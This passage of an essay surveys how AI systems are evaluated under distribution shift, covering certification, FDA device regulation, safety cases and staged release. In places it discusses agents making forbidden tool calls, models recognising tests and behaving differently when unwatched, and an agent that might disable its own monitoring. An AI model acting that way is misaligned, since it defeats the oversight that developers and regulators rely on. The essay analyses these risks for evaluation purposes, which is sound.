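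Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret such data. The contract would state the capability in question, the opportunities for failure, the conditions covered, how people recorded events and who controlled the records. They have not tested the proposal.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends operational design domains to general-purpose models, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Results from tool-using agents support assessing each use separately, because tests on one kind of task can greatly overstate safety on another. With neutral prompts, Cartagena and Teixeira found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 98% of runs about human resources but only 49% of runs about managing software systems. The averages for six models were 56% and 21%.

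Open-ended conversation is harder to limit. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that past conversations can't establish what users will type next, because that depends on the model's replies, the interface and the users' choices. They want regulators to require explicit limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions. A bank's customer-service assistant could probably meet this requirement, but a general chatbot would have to give up some of its uses to do so.

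The system also has to stay within its limits. A car can check its location against a map, but a language model has to determine from the text whether a request is within its purpose. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests this ability with 21 single-purpose agents, which should refuse requests outside their purpose and accept those inside it. The model's classification of requests can itself fail under distribution shift, so a limit that the model enforces on itself needs separate evidence that it works.

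### Testing under the expected shift

A developer who can predict how deployment will differ from testing can build that difference into the test. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, using networks that locate a person in an old German silver mine from a phone's magnetic-field readings. The networks had 95 possible outputs, most of which combined a numbered marker with a walking direction.

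The researchers trained 112 configurations under each of three ways of dividing the data. They measured each network's precision, which is the share of its predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over all locations.

| Test data | Median precision | Typical overstatement by the random split |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 0.992 | – |
| Recordings from a new phone | 0.797 | 0.14 |
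| Recordings from a new phone and a new person | 0.532 | 0.41 |

The last column gives the median difference between results for the same configuration, so it doesn't exactly equal the difference between the medians.

Part of the overstatement came from test data that nearly duplicated the training data. The networks read the data in windows of up to 700 readings, and each window could start one reading after the previous window started. Neighbouring windows could therefore share 699 of their 700 readings, and a random split put some in training and others in the test. When the researchers started windows 100 readings apart instead of two, precision on the random split fell by a median of 0.26, though the wider spacing also left less data for training. A language model has a similar advantage on a benchmark if its training data included close variants of the questions.

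The random split was also a poor way to choose a model. Over all 112 configurations, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.3 with the rankings on the two harder tests, which involved distribution shift, but this came entirely from 16 configurations that had learned almost nothing and did badly on every test. Among the other 96, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, while the rankings on the two harder tests had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. The random split could therefore be used to identify networks that didn't work, but not to predict which of the working ones would do well with a new phone or person.

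A shortcut may explain some of this. Giving the networks the phone's orientation as well as the three components of the magnetic field raised precision on the random split by a median of 0.17, but lowered it by 0.09 when the phone was new and by 0.05 when both the phone and the person were new.

Unusually, Platte and colleagues then returned after 34 months and tested the unchanged networks at the 42 of the original 95 locations that were still accessible. They used a phone that had not been on sale during training, and they tested the networks trained without one person's data on new data from that person. With the best type of input, these networks had a median precision of 0.42, compared with 0.66 in the hardest earlier test and 0.02 for guessing. Even a test designed around the expected shift had therefore been too optimistic.

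The networks may not account for all of the errors, because the researchers had to reconstruct the positions of markers that had been removed. When they also accepted the neighbouring location as correct, precision was 0.64, although that rule counts some lucky guesses.

The choice of measure could hide a failure here, much as overall accuracy can hide a fairness gap. Networks using one type of input had a respectable precision of 0.36 on the accessible locations, but that score did not count the errors where they placed the person in an inaccessible part of the mine, which typically happened 41% of the time.

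Harder tests gave better estimates but didn't produce more durable networks. After 34 months, median precision was 0.333 for configurations trained with the random split and 0.343 for matched configurations trained with a person held out.

Repeated training revealed another risk. One configuration had an average precision far above chance over 77 runs, but in 34 of them the network collapsed and always gave the same answer. Platte and colleagues therefore base the decision to deploy on the fifth percentile of performance across repeated runs. A developer who tests the exact copy she will release would notice a collapse anyway, so the result matters more to one who retrains a model regularly and assumes last year's test covers the new version.

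Fairness researchers can use the same approach by holding out whole hospitals, and developers of language models can hold out kinds of task or move from chat to tools. However, listing the phones and people that might change is much easier than listing what might change for a general assistant. This method also cannot rule out an effect of testing itself.

### Correcting for a shift and checking again

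A system can also decline the cases it is likely to get wrong. A selective predictor answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labelled examples to certify that precision was at least 90%.

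In one experiment, models sorted requests to an assistant by what the user wanted. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, to 30%, precision fell to 0.753.

This shift is fairly easy to correct, because out-of-scope requests look the same as before and have only become more common. In the original data, they were 6.25% of requests, or 100 in every 1,600. The developer can keep those 100 and a random 233 of the others, so that 30% are out of scope, and choose a new threshold on that set. With the exact proportions, this restored precision to 0.935 but reduced coverage to 0.455, so a person would have to handle more than half of the requests. With estimated proportions, coverage was 0.687 but precision was 0.867, below the target.

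Reweighting doesn't help if the requests stay the same and the right answers change. Suppose an airline changes its refund rules. Customers send the same messages, but some of the old answers are now wrong. Reweighting gives each example x the weight

p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common that input has become. If the mix of messages hasn't changed, every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. Collecting more messages wouldn't help either, because they would have the same distribution under both sets of rules. Somebody has to check the answers.

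Priye and colleagues simulated a difference between testing and deployment by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. At 5% severity, choosing a new threshold with fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold passed, so the system answered nothing.

Monitoring was too slow to protect the people already using the system. Within 2,000 probes, its detection figure for a 2.5% shift was only 11.3%, which is probably the share of trials in which it raised an alarm. The monitor compared the system's answers with the correct ones for 5% of traffic. If the probes were requests, it checked about 100 answers, and the shift would have added only two or three errors among them.

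A monitor that checks only a model's inputs would miss several kinds of change. Doctors may change the criteria for a diagnosis while the scans given to a medical model look the same. A user may withdraw a permission that their request to an agent doesn't mention. A model that recognises tests can also respond differently to requests that its developer can't tell apart.

Certification takes much more data when each group needs its own guarantee, as fairness often requires. If 5% of answers are wrong, a developer needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision in a single group. With 50 groups, she needs 450 from each, because she must allow for 50 chances of a false certificate. If 9% of answers are wrong, just below the 10% limit, she needs 13,407 from each. She could merge groups to reduce the number of examples needed, but a merged group can meet the precision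 target even when one of the groups within it does not. Priye and colleagues advise keeping legally defined and fairness-sensitive groups separate unless someone has specified in advance which mergers are acceptable.

The method also worked less well for an agent, Qwen2.5-14B, which made the correct tool call 83% of the time. The method could certify 79% of the agent's calls at a target of 80% precision, but only 17% at 90%. The researchers judged single calls for correctness, so the result doesn't show how well the method would prevent unsafe actions over a long task.

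After any correction, the recheck should cover more than the corrected measure. Yang and colleagues studied models that recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. Models with smaller gaps between age groups in missed illness tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match actual frequencies (correlation −0.85). A hospital that checked only missed illness could have chosen a model whose probabilities were misleading for one age group.

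### Local validation and monitoring

An X-ray model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere, so a hospital has good reason to test a model on its own patients. This takes a lot of data. If two groups each have a miss rate of around 20%, the hospital needs about 400 sick patients from each group to measure the difference to within 5 or 6 points. For collapsed lung, which appeared in 3.4% of X-rays in Yang and colleagues' Boston data, that means nearly 12,000 X-rays from each group. Many hospitals would have to wait years or pool data with other hospitals, and pooling can obscure local differences.

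US practice still relies heavily on tests before release. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, acknowledged that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes an FDA draft advising that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, counts more than 1,600 authorised AI devices and reports that regulators lack a central way to track them in use, which a new FDA contract is meant to provide.

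Generative AI makes the problem harder. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, sets out possible approaches but is not guidance. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs may be too large for the usual tests on a representative sample. It is considering an approach inspired by how authorities examine and license clinicians. Evaluators would assess the finished device as people will use it, not just the general model inside it.

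*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the checks under consideration. Before release, they include shadow deployment, in which a device processes real cases without affecting anyone's care. After release, they include periodic benchmarks and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, supports the discussion but has found the agency reluctant to make that trade in practice.

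Shadow deployment tests a device on the right patients, but doesn't show how people will use its answers. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people considered ten medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources, even though the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out information, some models misread what users wrote, and some users didn't follow good advice.

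Local validation also works best when a model is used in a well-defined setting. A hospital has a definite group of patients, and its doctors often learn the correct diagnosis eventually. A company whose model has countless uses may never learn what happened after a conversation ended. It can't easily find an expert for every use, and one update to the model can make thousands of local tests out of date.

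The businesses that build products on the model could test their own uses, but the developer may hold the most useful records. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best evidence often has an interest in the result. They recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data instead of excluding that organisation, since evaluation may be impossible without its records.

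### Safety cases and evidence from use

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer who wants to let an agent manage a company's software might base her case on four claims.

1. The agent rarely exceeds its authority in tests.
2. The tests represent the company's actual tasks.
3. The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
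4. Other software or people will stop most of the remaining violations before they cause serious harm.

A behavioural test directly supports only claim 1. Fairness failures are a reason to doubt claim 2, and evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt claim 3. If the developer is 99% confident of claim 1 but only 70% confident of claim 3, she can't be more than 70% confident that all four are true, however many ordinary tests she adds. Writing the claims separately makes this easier to notice, but it doesn't strengthen a weak claim, and a long document could give people more confidence than its evidence justifies.

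*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* formalizes this kind of dependence by using each layer's guarantee as the next layer's assumption. It treats drift from the certified conditions as an open problem, so claim 2 would still need evidence from elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", under which an institution must act if the evidence stops supporting a claim. It must narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions the claim affected.

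Staged release supplies some of the missing evidence. A developer gives a system to a few users, watches what happens, and then admits more users or grants more permissions. This tests claim 2 on real tasks while limiting the harm. However, early users may differ from later ones, and rare failures may not appear before the system is released more widely. For example, a first stage of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, but that failure would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

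Evaluations built from real usage can provide similar evidence before release. OpenAI's method of simulating deployment uses recent conversations to forecast a new model's misbehaviour, and the developer can later compare each forecast with what actually happens. A developer who forecast a rate of 0.1% and found 0.3% would know to trust the next forecast less. Test cases taken from real conversations may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. However, the forecasts only reflect the traffic sampled, so they can't cover high-stakes tasks that people don't yet give to models.

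### Whether repeated testing is enough

The FDA's comparison with clinicians suggests an argument for broad, repeated tests. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge, colleagues supervise her early work, and patients can complain later, but nobody proves that she will be safe with every future patient. A developer could similarly test a model on many tasks, release it gradually and correct the failures that appear. This seems reasonable when failures are common enough to notice and people can undo the harm.

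Passing a test is less reassuring for a general model than for a doctor. Hospitals have long experience of how doctors behave after passing their examinations. One doctor's failure also affects only her own patients, whereas copies of a model share the same flaws and may serve millions of people. Both doctors and models may behave better under supervision, but hospitals know roughly how much this matters for doctors, and developers have much less experience of the effect in models.

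Repeating tests that a model can recognise can't show whether it behaves well only because it recognises them. Mukundan and colleagues similarly argue that when institutions infer hidden personal qualities from data, more observations of the same kind don't help. Evidence of a different kind might help, such as the model's behaviour in real use or measurements of its internals, though internal measures have had mixed results so far.

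A supporter of repeated testing could reply that nobody can yet provide conclusive evidence of this other kind, so requiring it would block useful systems indefinitely. This objection is strong for a skin classifier or a customer-service assistant, whose errors people can find and correct, but weaker for an agent that could disable its own monitoring or cause irreversible harm, because the first failure anyone observes might come too late to correct. The developer of such an agent would need either good evidence that it behaves the same way outside tests or safeguards that work even if it doesn't.
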